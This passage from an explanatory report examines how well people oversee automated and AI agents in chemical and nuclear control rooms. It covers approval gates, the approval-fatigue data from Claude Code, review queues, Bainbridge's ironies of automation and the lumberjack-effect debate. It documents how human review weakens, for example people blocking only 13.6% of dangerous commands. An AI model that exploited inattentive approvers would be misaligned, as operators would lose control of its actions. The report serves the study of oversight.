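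Requiring approval may not make people check more carefully than giving them a veto. Manzey and colleagues describe an earlier study of the same task by Lorenz and others (2002), in which one version of the aid acted by itself unless the student stopped it within a fixed time. Students with that version spent longer checking the diagnosis than students who received advice and carried it out themselves. People can finish sooner by approving sooner, but checking quickly doesn't shorten a fixed countdown. The comparison is hard to interpret because the groups in the earlier study worked under different time pressure.

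### Leaving only the last step to a person

Hancock (2013) compared partial with full automation in *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance*. Twelve pilots in a flight simulator had to follow a set path, respond to warning lights and gauges, and attack ground targets. With partial automation, the computer found and identified each target and the pilot released the weapon. With full automation, the computer also released the weapon, and the pilot had to keep count of the targets it had destroyed correctly.

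When the pilots kept control of the last step, they responded to the lights and gauges in 3.3 seconds on average, compared with 3.8 seconds under full automation, but they followed the flight path less accurately. They reported no difference in workload, although Hancock had expected full automation to be more stressful because the pilots would be responsible for an action they did not control.

Hancock sees the result as support for leaving weapon release to the pilot, but it is modest evidence for approval gates in general. The benefit was half a second on one task, and performance was poorer on the task the pilots considered most important. Each automated trial lasted six minutes and had six targets. The pilots made almost no mistakes with the targets, so the experiment could hardly show which arrangement was better at preventing them.

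### AI recommendations in a simulated control room

*Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar test in a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. The 48 volunteers, most of them students, ran the plant with written procedures on a screen. For 25 of them, an AI also named the fault and recommended what to do, including exact settings. They had to make the changes themselves, because the AI couldn't act even with their approval.

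Volunteers with the AI responded faster when the methanol tank's pressure control failed and when the tank lost its main nitrogen supply. In the third and hardest scenario, where they had to keep the reactor from overheating while a colleague dealt with a fault on site, the AI made no significant difference to their speed. It lowered their frustration but not their overall workload. When the researchers questioned volunteers during the runs, those with the AI scored lower on situation awareness than those without it. In questionnaires afterwards, the two groups rated their own awareness about the same, so the volunteers with the AI may not have noticed that they were following the process less closely.

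Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) analysed more data from the same experiment, including eye movements, in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*. During the critical alarm, people with the AI looked more at its suggestions than at the written procedures. They set the controls more accurately and had fewer alarms than people without it, but the plant ended up in much the same condition in both groups. Abbas and colleagues warn that operators could come to rely on the system too much.

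Some details complicate that warning. Among the volunteers with the AI, those who followed its suggestions most closely tended to have higher awareness scores, which doesn't fit the idea that they were obeying without thinking. The published paper also reports better overall performance with the AI, but the preprint, *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, reports the reverse, so that measure deserves little weight. Because the researchers treated the AI's advice as ideal throughout, the experiment shows how people respond to good recommendations but not how many bad ones they would have caught.

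### How often people approve an AI agent's requests

Programmers' use of AI agents now provides data on what happens when people approve an agent's actions all day. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask the user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that users approve 97% of these requests. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, had earlier cited a company figure of 93%. Anthropic calls the underlying problem approval fatigue, which its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve.

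A high approval rate doesn't prove fatigue, because a perfectly careful reviewer would approve 97 of 100 requests if 97 were harmless. Anthropic says that most requests probably are for safe, routine commands. A better test is to include dangerous requests and count how many of them people block. According to Hyrax, a software blog, Anthropic did this and found that people blocked only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic used these results to justify replacing most approvals with its own classifier, so an independent replication would be valuable.

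Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes before starting work, and infers that they read plans carefully but click through individual requests. That may be true, but people also have more reasons to reject a plan than an individual request. They may want the work done differently, and rejecting a plan for that reason doesn't show that they would have noticed a danger.

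Experienced users often stop approving each step. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* describes a study in which they let the agent work longer without approval but interrupted it more often when something looked unusual. They had chosen to move from approving each action (human-in-the-loop) to supervising and intervening when needed (human-on-the-loop).

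None of these rates can be applied directly to a control room. Plant operators are trained for a particular process, and the physical, often irreversible consequences of a bad approval should make them more careful. An agent that changes targets a few times an hour would also request approval far less often than one that edits files. But a good agent would give the operator long runs of correct proposals, and Manzey's students accepted wrong advice after as few as five correct recommendations. The programming data are a reason to measure how many planted errors operators catch late in a shift, because a plant's approval rate alone would not show this.

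### What happens when proposals queue

Even a careful reviewer can protect the plant only if they answer in time. If an agent makes 12 proposals an hour and the operator takes four minutes to review each one, reviewing takes up 48 minutes of every hour, or 80% of the operator's time, which seems to leave some slack.

If a proposal arrived exactly every five minutes and each review took exactly four, nothing would ever have to wait. But proposals arrive irregularly, and some are harder to judge than others. The simplest queueing model assumes that arrivals and review times are both random, and that the operator takes proposals in order. The average time from a proposal's arrival to the operator's decision is then

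*T* = 1 / (*μ* − *λ*)

where *λ* is the number of proposals that arrive per hour and *μ* is the number the operator could review per hour without a break. Here *μ* is 15 and *λ* is 12, so *T* is one third of an hour, or 20 minutes. Four of those minutes are the review itself and the other 16 are waiting.

| Proposals per hour | Share of the operator's time | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|---|
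| 6 | 40% | 7 minutes |
| 9 | 60% | 10 minutes |
| 12 | 80% | 20 minutes |
| 14 | 93% | 60 minutes |
| 15 | 100% | No stable average; the backlog keeps growing |

A twenty-minute delay is acceptable when raising the polystyrene reactor from 130 °C to 132 °C. It would also have been short enough for the drifting composition in Alhazmi's simulation, which took about six hours to trip the plant under basic control. It is far too long for the quickest fault in Vyas and Mercangöz's tests, which stopped the plant in about seven minutes. About 70% of proposals in this queue would take longer than seven minutes.

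In the formaldehyde plant, the AI looked only ten minutes ahead. When the methanol tank lost its main nitrogen supply, its pressure began to fall. The backup supply took two minutes to start, and the operator had to slow a pump in the meantime to keep the pressure from dropping too fast. If the recommendation to switch supplies had waited behind three or four others, the tank would have gone on losing pressure before the two-minute startup began.

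The operator could deal with urgent proposals first. If they finish the current review before turning to an occasional urgent proposal, the urgent one takes about seven minutes on average from arrival to decision, which is still as long as the quickest fault allows. This also assumes the agent can tell which proposals are urgent. Real faults lengthen the delay because they tend to produce several proposals at once, just when alarms and telephone calls are taking up the operator's time.

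The easiest way to shorten the queue is to review less carefully. Cutting each review from four minutes to two reduces the average time to a decision from 20 minutes to just over three. An operator under pressure would see the benefit of skimming immediately, but would see the harm only when a proposal was wrong.

### What the plant does when nobody answers

If a programmer doesn't answer an approval request from Claude Code, the work waits. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* presents this as an inconvenience, because users can't start a large task and walk away. The files don't change in the meantime, but in a chemical plant the process keeps going while the request waits.

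That matters little if the proposal is meant to improve production, but if it is meant to correct a fault, the fault continues. In the formaldehyde plant, the tank's pressure keeps falling, which increases the risk that the tank will collapse inwards.

An agent should treat a refusal differently from an unanswered request, even though both have the same immediate effect on the plant. An operator who refuses has probably considered the proposal and may have another remedy in mind, so the agent should leave the matter alone or offer an alternative. An unanswered request may have gone unseen, so the agent should sound a louder alarm or call someone else.

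An operator who approves actions one by one can also judge each step without seeing where the series leads. In a grade change from 130 °C to 145 °C, the agent might request approval to raise the reactor temperature, and later to divert the plastic to a tank for off-specification material. If the operator approves the first request but is dealing with an alarm when the second arrives, off-specification plastic flows into the storage for good product. Alhazmi's validator had a similar problem when it passed every action in a series that ended in a trip. The agent could instead request approval for the whole grade change in advance, but the operator would then be supervising the individual steps rather than approving them, and would need a way to stop the sequence safely partway through.

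Engineers therefore have to decide in advance what the system should do when an operator doesn't answer each kind of proposal. Keeping the last accepted target, as Rosenthal's program does, suits a proposal to improve production. Moving automatically to a safe state, as in Vyas, Gill and colleagues' design, suits a worsening fault, although with a human reviewer it could cause a shutdown whenever the operator was slow. For a simple and urgent action, such as starting a standby pump, it may be better to let the automation act and inform the operator. Proposals also need an expiry time, because conditions may have changed if an operator approves a setpoint 20 minutes after the agent calculated it.

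## What does an operator lose while automation runs the process?

An operator who switches an agent off may have to run the process by hand immediately. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why long periods of automatic control leave people badly prepared for this. She wrote mainly about process plants, and control engineers and AI researchers still use her argument.

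### Bainbridge's argument

A designer who thinks of operators as slow and unreliable will automate as much of their work as possible. But designers can only automate what they can specify in advance. In the polystyrene plant, that includes holding the reactor at 130 °C but not working out why a pump has started making an odd noise. The operators keep what Bainbridge describes as the tasks "which the designer cannot think how to automate".

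Bainbridge argues that automation can make the hard parts of an operator's job harder by taking away the easy parts. Operators are left mostly with watching the automation and taking over when it can't cope. Something is usually wrong with the process by then, so taking over requires more skill than ordinary running. Operators used to develop that skill through ordinary running, which the automation now does.

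Automation is also hard to monitor. A company installs automatic control because it does the job better than the operators, then asks the operators to check that it is working properly. If the computer makes decisions faster than a person and uses more variables, operators can't work through each decision in time to check it. They can only judge whether it looks acceptable, and the company may have bought the computer because it didn't think their judgement was good enough.

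Bainbridge relied on other people's studies and reported no experiment of her own. Her argument also depends on how much the operators still do, and she accepts that people who deal with alarms all day get plenty of practice. In some of the plants she has in mind, startup is manual while normal running and shutdown are automatic, so operators practise startups only as often as the plant starts up.

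Operators can lose their attention, their knowledge of what the process is doing now, their understanding of how it behaves, and their manual skill. These fade at very different speeds.

### Attention

Citing laboratory studies of vigilance (the ability to keep watching for rare events), Bainbridge concludes that even a highly motivated person can effectively watch a display for only about half an hour when very little happens on it. A shift can last twelve hours, so alarms have to do the basic monitoring, but somebody still has to notice if the alarms stop working.

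The half-hour limit applies to people who only watch. Operators who control a process by hand notice odd behaviour in the variables they are using, though they may miss it in others. Some plants make operators keep a log so that they look at the readings, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Similarly, some of Manzey's students opened the right readings without taking them in.

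People may also stop checking because they trust the automation too much, which researchers call complacency. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019), a review of the evidence, describes an experiment by Prinzel and others (2001). In two 40-minute sessions, 40 students watched an automated system for failures while they managed fuel and did a tracking task by hand. Beforehand, they filled in a questionnaire about their attitudes to everyday automation, such as cash machines. Those whose answers suggested a tendency to complacency were worse at monitoring.

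They were also worse at tracking, which involved no automation for them to trust. Their complacency scores correlated strongly (0.71) with how often they had everyday lapses such as missing road signs. The questionnaire may therefore have partly measured how inattentive people were in general.

Gawron also describes experiments by Riley in which people could let a computer sort letters from numbers. The computer was right 50% or 90% of the time, depending on the condition. Only 35% of the students used it under normal conditions and 50% when they were busier, so they did not trust it blindly. But they didn't use it less after it had failed, and when Riley tested pilots, a third of them kept using it throughout the failure. Some may have noticed the failure and expected the computer to recover.

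Distraction is another common cause. Jones and Endsley (1996) analysed 143 aviation incident reports and found that the largest problem with situation awareness was failure to monitor, most often because another task had distracted the crew. An operator dealing with a compressor at the other end of the plant could miss a change in the reactor in the same way.

Automatic control can hide a developing fault even from an attentive operator. Suppose dirt builds up in the polystyrene reactor's cooling jacket over several weeks. The temperature controller holds the reactor at 130 °C by opening the cooling valve a little further each day, from 60% to 70% and eventually to 95%. Once the valve is fully open, the temperature starts to rise. An operator setting the valve by hand would have noticed that it had to be opened further each day to hold the same temperature. Bainbridge therefore wants automation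 to detect unusual movements of this kind as well as variables that cross a limit.

### Knowing what the process is doing now

According to Bainbridge, an operator controlling a process remembers its latest readings along with the predictions and decisions they have made about it, including what they intend to do next. On a hot afternoon, the operator of the polystyrene reactor might know that the cooling valve has little travel left and that the last increase in feed took longer than usual to show, and might already have decided to cut the feed if the temperature rises another degree. Someone who has only been watching the agent can see the same valve position but hasn't made a plan.

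Building this knowledge takes time. Bainbridge notes that operators of manual plants may come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator wouldn't have that long during the seven-minute fault in Vyas and Mercangöz's tests, but would during the six-hour drift in Alhazmi's. Bainbridge's figure describes a working habit, not a measured minimum, and an operator who has been supervising the agent all day should catch up faster than someone who has just arrived. If a failure develops within seconds and without warning, even an operator who understands the process perfectly can't react in time, so Bainbridge says the response has to be automatic.

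In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested how automation affects this kind of knowledge. They automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules, and studied how people coped after it failed. Low situation awareness went with slower decisions after the failure. How much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had over the task.

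Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of the low awareness was a change from active to passive processing. People who work out a decision have to connect the facts, but people who watch a program decide can take in the facts without connecting them. If this is right, showing the operator more information won't solve the problem by itself. The correlation between low awareness and slow decisions doesn't show that one caused the other.

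### Ten ways of sharing a task

According to *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), designers had usually given each task entirely to a person or entirely to a machine. Researchers hoped that sharing each task between the two would keep people involved. Most studies of levels of automation have aimed to reduce the out-of-the-loop problem, according to the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review of research on people working with AI.

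In *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (1997), Kaber and Endsley compared ten levels of automation, different from Sheridan and Verplank's ten, in one experiment. They divided a task into monitoring, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out, then gave each part to the person, the computer or both.

Thirty students watched coloured boxes move towards the centre of a screen at different speeds. They earned points for eliminating boxes and lost points for any that reached the centre. There were too many boxes to eliminate them all, so the students needed a strategy. Each student did four ten-minute trials. In two of them, the automation failed three times at random moments, and the student had to do everything by hand for one minute. In the other two, the researchers froze the simulation three times and asked the student what was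 on the screen, what it meant and what would happen next.

The table gives results for five of the ten levels. Comprehension is how well the students understood which boxes mattered most and how far each task had progressed.

| Level | Who generates options | Who selects | Who carries it out | Comprehension | Recovery after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action support | Person | Person | Both | Poorer | Better |
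| Batch processing | Person | Person | Computer | Poorer | Among the two worst |
| Blended decision making | Both | Both | Computer | Better | Not among the two worst |
| Automated decision making | Both | Computer | Computer | Better | Among the two worst |
| Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Better | Not among the two worst |

Students took longest to regain control after two levels of automation, batch processing and automated decision making, and they then processed fewer boxes by hand. At both levels, the system lined up boxes in advance for the computer to process. Kaber and Endsley think the students were concentrating on future boxes and paying too little attention to the current ones. Something similar could happen to an operator who plans the next grade change while an agent runs the current one.

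The students, however, understood the task better at four highly automated levels, including full automation, than when working by hand or at any other level. Kaber and Endsley suggest that the computer's help in selecting boxes gave the students more time to look at the screen. The level of automation made no significant difference to what students noticed or how well they predicted what would happen next.

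The two measures conflict for automated decision making, where students understood the task well but recovered slowly. In *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*, slides for a 2000 talk, Endsley described the people who had queued tasks in advance as the most out of the loop. That description fits their slow recovery better than their comprehension scores. A plant that tests only whether its operators understand what the agent is doing could therefore miss problems they have taking over. Kaber and Endsley concluded that intermediate levels of automation were promising, but the two levels with the worst recovery were both intermediate.

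Workload may explain why automation seemed to reduce awareness in the navigation study but improved comprehension here. The students with the boxes were under constant time pressure, so help with choosing gave them a chance to think. On a quiet night, an operator already has time to think, and automation removes a reason to think. Older studies that Bainbridge cites fit this explanation. In one, people controlled a single loop better by hand, but performance in a complex cockpit simulator was better with an autopilot.

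Evidence from a similar experiment is mixed on whether regular spells of manual control keep people involved. In Kaber's dissertation, *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*, 30 people did a control task while also watching a gauge. The automation ran at one of five levels, for anywhere from none to all of the time. The share of time under automation affected workload and how well people watched the gauge, but it had little effect on their awareness, which depended more on the level of automation. Handing the reactor back to the operator for part of each shift may therefore improve their awareness less than changing how the agent and the operator share the work.

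It is unclear how far any of this applies to a console operator. Kaber and Endsley's students had three failures in a ten-minute trial and could expect another at any moment, whereas an operator works a twelve-hour shift and might go months without one. The boxes kept coming the same way after a failure, so the students took over an ordinary task. An operator is more likely to take over because the plant itself is in trouble, and a mistake with one vessel can affect another an hour later. These differences make the operator's job harder than the students', but an operator also has colleagues to ask for help and years of experience with the plant.

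Kaber himself later questioned how well research on levels of automation describes people's behaviour in complex systems. In a response, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed that researchers should move from constrained, artificial tasks to the problems that designers of real systems face.

### Understanding and skill that fade without practice

An operator can lose years of experience, unlike a student who learns a task in the morning and finishes it in the afternoon. Someone who has run a plant by hand knows, for example, that the reactor responds slowly after a change of feed and that a certain valve sticks in cold weather. Bainbridge says people develop this kind of knowledge only by using it and seeing the results, and find it harder to recall if they rarely need it. They won't understand or remember much classroom teaching unless they also do practical exercises.

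In 1983, many of the people who supervised automated plants had once run them by hand. Bainbridge warned that these plants were "riding on their skills" and that later generations wouldn't have the same experience. The same could happen at the Yokkaichi plant. Veteran operators who had set the two valves by hand could judge the AI's instructions before it took control in 2022. An operator who joined after that may never have balanced the column alone for a whole shift, and would have less experience when deciding whether to stop the AI.

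Written procedures help, but they can't cover every fault. Bainbridge finds it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then keep them in the plant to provide intelligence. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) makes the related criticism that human-factors specialists tend to treat variation in how people work as a liability, although few of their own solutions would succeed without people's ability to adapt. An operator who understands the process poorly can still follow every procedure correctly, so nobody may notice the problem until a fault occurs that the procedures don't cover.

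Manual skill is easier to observe. Bainbridge cites studies of operators moving a process from one steady value to another. Experienced operators took as few actions as possible, and the process moved smoothly to the new value. With inexperienced operators, the process swung above and below the target.

The difference comes from knowing how far to move a valve and how long to wait. Suppose opening the reactor's cooling valve by one percentage point lowers the temperature by half a degree, but takes twenty minutes to have its full effect. An operator who wants a drop of two degrees should open the valve by four points and wait. Someone who has forgotten about the delay might open it by four points, see little change after five minutes, add another four, and do the same again five minutes later. The reactor is now heading for a drop of six degrees, so the operator has to close the valve again,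 perhaps by too much. Bainbridge points out that such operators also can't easily tell whether a fault or their own last move is making the process behave strangely.

She says that skills deteriorate when people don't use them, particularly the fine control of size and timing, but gives no figure for how fast. The studies she cites compare experienced with inexperienced operators, so they show what skill could be lost but not how quickly. To measure the rate, researchers would have to train operators to the same standard and retest them after different numbers of weeks or months without practice. The slight loss of control skill among Manzey's approval group is little help, because those students were beginners and had used the aid for only two hours.

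Losing skill can also affect how operators feel about their work. If they know they can take over, the responsibility is easier to bear. Otherwise, Bainbridge writes, they have a job that is very boring but carries a lot of responsibility. She knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. But automation doesn't have to be bad for operators. A preliminary study she cites linked easily controlled processes to less stress and better health, whether people controlled them by hand or good automation did.

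Better automation also gives operators less practice at dealing with its failures. An operator who works 180 twelve-hour shifts a year is on duty about a quarter of the time. If someone has to take over from the agent once a month, that operator will do it about three times a year. If it happens only once every two years, the same operator will do it about once every eight years, and a new operator may join a shift where nobody has ever done it. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

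## Do the laboratory findings hold for professional control-room crews?

Researchers have studied degrees of automation mostly with students, using tasks that take minutes or hours to learn. Licensed operators know their plant, work in crews and rehearse emergencies on simulators, so they may cope better when automation fails. Human-factors researchers disagree about whether they do. Their dispute is over the lumberjack effect, the claim that the more of a task a machine does, the better the task goes while the machine works and the worse it goes when it fails. The name comes from the idea that a taller tree falls harder.

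### Pooling 18 experiments

In 2014, Onnasch and colleagues tested this claim by pooling 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. The experiments measured performance in different ways, such as the time taken to find a fault or the accuracy of a decision, and few reported the size of their effects, so Onnasch and colleagues used only the order of the results. They ranked the conditions in each experiment twice, from least to most automated and from worst to best result. Conditions that did not differ significantly shared a rank.

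They then compared the two rankings using Kendall's τ, which looks at every pair of conditions. In the form that allows for shared ranks, it is

τ = (*C* − *D*) / √(*A* × *R*)

where *C* is the number of pairs in which the more automated condition did better, *D* the number in which it did worse, *A* the number of pairs that differ in automation and *R* the number that differ in result. Suppose people do best with the highest of three degrees of automation and equally well with the other two. Then *C* is 2, *D* is 0, *A* is 3 and *R* is 2, so τ is 2/√6, or 0.82. A value of 1 means that every increase in automation improved the result, and −1 means that every increase made it worse.

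| Measure | Experiments | Average τ with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

The averages fit the lumberjack effect, although the workload result fell just short of statistical significance. Results varied a lot between experiments. In five of the nine experiments that included a breakdown, more automation made performance worse afterwards. Awareness fell in five experiments, rose in two and didn't change in four.

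The drop in performance after a breakdown seemed to depend on which part of the work the automation took over. Six of the experiments compared automation that only gathered or analysed information with automation that also selected an action. In these six, the average τ was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. Onnasch and colleagues think that people understand a situation better if they choose the actions themselves. If so, an approval gate doesn't prevent the drop, because the agent has already chosen the action by the time the operator sees it.

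The −0.90 figure is less reliable than it looks. Only two of the six experiments appear to have measured performance after a breakdown, and both came from Manzey's group in Berlin. In one of them, which used the simulated life-support system, students who had approved repairs later controlled the oxygen slightly worse. The method uses only ranks, so that slight drop counts as −0.82, the same as a total collapse would.

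Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students. Jamieson and Skraaning looked separately at the other four in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*. Air traffic controllers showed no effect of the degree of automation on any measure. Of the two experiments in which military personnel controlled drones, one found no effect and the other found that more automation made routine performance worse. Only airline pilots showed the expected benefit. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that there was little evidence for the lumberjack effect in complex work.

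But the pilots were those in Sarter and Schroeder's icing experiment, and when the aid was wrong, they made fewer correct decisions than unaided pilots. That looks like the drop in performance that the lumberjack effect predicts, and it occurred in professionals. Neither analysis includes this result under performance after a breakdown, presumably because the aid gave bad advice instead of breaking down.

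### Licensed operators in a nuclear simulator

Jamieson and Skraaning had better data of their own, from four older experiments on full-scope nuclear simulators, which are replica control rooms driven by a model of the whole plant. They reanalysed the four experiments in a 2018 set of slides, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, and published one of them in 2019 as a direct test of the lumberjack effect. That experiment took place in 2002 at the Halden Reactor Project, an international research programme in Norway.

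Eight crews of licensed operators ran test procedures on the plant's pressure relief system. In one condition they worked through the procedures manually. In the other three, a computerised procedure system did progressively more of the work. During the scenarios, equipment failed, such as a valve that didn't close, and the crew had to find and manage the fault. The researchers measured the crews' response times, performance, workload and situation awareness. They also asked the operators how difficult it was to keep track of the procedures as they were carried out.

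The degree of automation had no significant effect on response time, performance or workload. Awareness improved with more automation, although the result was right at the threshold of statistical significance. However, the operators reported more difficulty at higher degrees of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning gave more weight to the performance measures and concluded that the lumberjack model had little to offer designers of complex systems.

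### Whether it was a fair test

In 2020, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the study had not properly tested the lumberjack effect, because the valve broke but the procedure system kept working. To test the effect, the researchers would have had to take the procedure system away or make it recommend wrong steps. A working assistant might well help a crew deal with a broken valve, so there was no reason to expect more automation to make the crew worse at it.

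This is the most serious objection. In the polystyrene plant, an experiment of this kind would show how operators deal with a failed cooling pump while the agent is working properly, but not how they deal with a failure of the agent itself.

Wickens and colleagues also pointed out that the experiment didn't measure routine performance, so it couldn't compare the benefits of automation with its drawbacks. Jamieson and Skraaning listed the lack of an effect under routine performance in both of their 2018 summaries, but in 2019 they treated it as a finding about performance after a failure. Either label makes some sense, because the plant was in trouble while the automation was running normally.

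The awareness measure asked operators how important various readings were in the plant's current state. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open or closed, and Wickens and colleagues argue that people need the latter knowledge in a failure. They also suspect that the measure partly reflects general knowledge of the plant. This second objection is weaker because the same crews worked in all four conditions, and what they already knew about the plant can't by itself explain why their scores rose with automation.

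Eight crews may also have been too few to reveal a difference in performance. If the slowdown from more automation varied between crews with a standard deviation of one minute, a simple comparison of two conditions would have an 80% chance of detecting it only if the average slowdown was at least about 70 seconds. A smaller delay could go undetected and still matter in a fast-moving fault. Jamieson and Skraaning acknowledged that differences between the scenarios might have hidden an effect, but they pointed out that other experiments at Halden had used similar methods and found the effects researchers expected.

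Finally, Wickens and colleagues objected that Jamieson and Skraaning had dismissed the operators' ratings, which fitted the lumberjack effect and were the most direct evidence on the question. But ratings can be wrong, as the volunteers' ratings of their own awareness seem to have been in the simulated formaldehyde plant. The nuclear operators may have noticed a real problem that the other measures did not detect, or they may have found the automated procedures awkward to follow.

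Jamieson and Skraaning answered each of these criticisms in *The Harder They Fall* (2020) and still warned designers that there was no good evidence for the lumberjack model in complex work. Wickens and colleagues call its use in such settings an open question, so the two sides are closer than their papers' titles suggest. Neither side has shown that professional crews are immune to the effect.

### Other evidence from simulators

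Another of the reanalysed experiments did measure both routine and failure performance. In 2002, researchers tested automated procedures on a simulator belonging to EDF, the French electricity company. Jamieson and Skraaning report that more automation made routine work more efficient but had no effect on failure performance, awareness or workload. The gain in routine work fits the lumberjack effect, but the effect would also have made failure performance worse.

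The EDF experiment has problems too. The participants were mostly engineers, worked alone instead of in crews and didn't have to use the procedure system. Judging from the published statistics, there were only about six of them, so finding no harm is weak evidence that there isn't any. Jamieson and Skraaning also suggest that the harm may begin only above a certain degree of automation, which these procedures may not have reached.

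In a more ambitious trial at Halden in 2009, automation brought a simulated nuclear plant from a cold start to 50% power and did basic monitoring. The operators stepped in when systems failed. The researchers searched the crews' performance data for signs that someone had lost track of the plant. They classed 127 cases as in the loop and 17 as probably out of the loop, then had experts examine the 17 using recordings, simulator logs and interviews. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected loss of performance had not occurred.

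Few other studies have put professional operators in charge of a highly automated startup. But the researchers varied the displays, staffing and scenario difficulty, not the degree of automation, so they couldn't tell whether crews would have done better with less automation. The crews had also never used automation that controlled a whole plant, so they may have watched it more closely than they would after a year of uneventful startups.

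Outside the nuclear industry, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson compared three degrees of automation in a railway signalling simulator in 2015. At the lowest, the signaller set every route by hand, and at the highest, an automated system set the routes from the timetable. Signallers reported less workload with more automation, even when train services were disrupted, and their performance varied least at the highest degree. As in Halden's procedure experiment, the disruption was in the system being controlled, and the automation kept working.

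Results that support the lumberjack effect more clearly tend to come from simpler tasks. Le Blanc, Spielman and colleagues (2015), in *Enabling Situation Awareness Under High Levels of Automation*, used a simulated chemical plant at Idaho National Laboratory, a nuclear research centre in the United States. They had designed the task for people who weren't operators, because trained operators were hard to recruit. It involved keeping several linked processes within limits while the required output changed. The researchers compared four arrangements:

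- people did everything by hand;
- the automation offered possible actions, the person chose one and the automation carried it out;
- the person could hand over any of four parts of the job to the automation and take it back;
- the automation did everything and the person supervised.

More automation improved performance in normal running but worsened awareness and performance when something went wrong, including when the automation itself failed. Letting people decide what to hand over worked better in normal running than offering them possible actions. It didn't improve their awareness or handling of faults, although the researchers had hoped it would. People managed faults about as well when choosing from the offered actions as when working by hand. That arrangement is close to an approval gate, except that the person has to choose an action instead of accepting a single recommendation.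 The difference may matter if, as Onnasch and colleagues think, choosing helps people keep track of the situation.

It may be hard to say how automated a real plant is. In a Halden experiment from 1998, experts classified six nuclear scenarios by how automated they were. Jamieson and Skraaning later tried to confirm the classifications from records of what the automatic equipment and the operators had done. They counted actions, added up how long each kind of equipment was active and combined the figures in several ways, but almost any classification was possible, depending on the formula. They also cite a report for the US aviation regulator, which found that several airlines gave up rigid definitions of automation levels because pilots combine autopilot functions in too many ways.

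This objection is a good reason not to predict operators' performance from a level of automation assigned to a whole refinery. It applies less strongly to comparisons between two versions of the same tool, such as an agent that lists three remedies and an agent that recommends one.

### What counts as an automation failure

The argument about the broken valve was partly about how to define automation failure. In 2023, Skraaning and Jamieson proposed a broader definition. According to *Framing Automation and Human Error* (van Paassen, Landman and colleagues, 2024), it covers failures of single components, of the way automatic functions work together, and of the interaction between people and automation. A separate category covers human and organisational mistakes.

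Van Paassen and colleagues suggest classifying failures by how they arise instead of how they appear. They use "failure" for any case in which automation stops people from achieving their goals, even if all the equipment works. The table applies their four classes to the polystyrene reactor.

| Class | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | A sensor, actuator, calculation or power supply fails | The temperature sensor sticks at 130 °C while the reactor heats up |
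| Design-induced | The automation does what its designers specified, in conditions they didn't foresee | During a startup, the agent responds to a falling temperature as if the reactor were running steadily |
| Coordination | The person can't follow the automation, or the two use different information | The agent cuts the feed because of a forecast that the operator can't see |
| Systemic | Several automatic functions interfere with one another or compete for attention | The agent raises the feed while an optimiser raises the temperature, and together they use up the cooling |

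In one design-induced failure, a panel came off a Boeing 737 MAX in 2024 and the cabin lost pressure. A device automatically opened the flight-deck door, as intended, but the door slammed into a lavatory door and blocked it. Designers have to imagine the situations in which their automation will operate, and van Paassen and colleagues argue that this is hardest when a system's surroundings are varied and poorly defined. Road traffic is one of their examples, and a lift in its shaft is the opposite. A chemical plant is more like the lift in steady operation, but less so during a startup or after a fault.

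They also argue that current automation follows rules without understanding what the rules are for, so people have to supply that understanding. Their main example is MCAS, the 737 MAX software that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated a stall. On two flights that ended in fatal crashes, the sensor had indicated a stall from the start, even though the aircraft was climbing normally. A person who could see the reading and knew what the software was for would have suspected the sensor.

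This description fits the language models in Alhazmi's simulated plant less well, because they did look for the causes of disturbances, although they sometimes got them wrong.

Other contributors to the same debate doubt that automation should be the focus. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) stresses the information that displays give people, both when automation fails and when it works as designed but still contributes to an accident. Cooke, in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, places failures within a larger system of several people and machines. Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, argues that the concept of automation failure becomes less useful as the system's boundaries widen, and prefers to allow several definitions.

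A broad definition of "automation failure" is useful to accident investigators, who need to consider everything that may have contributed, but it is less useful for predicting how operators will perform. A dead sensor, a wrong diagnosis and a blank screen place different demands on an operator, so a single result for all three could hide the differences that matter most in a plant.

### An agent at the edge of its competence

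Suppose an agent learned to control the polystyrene reactor when the cooling jacket was clean. Dirt has since built up in the jacket, so on a hot day the reactor has less spare cooling than the agent's model predicts. The agent proposes raising the feed. Its sensors are accurate and its software is running as written, so no alarm sounds, and the operator has to recognise that the forecast is wrong.

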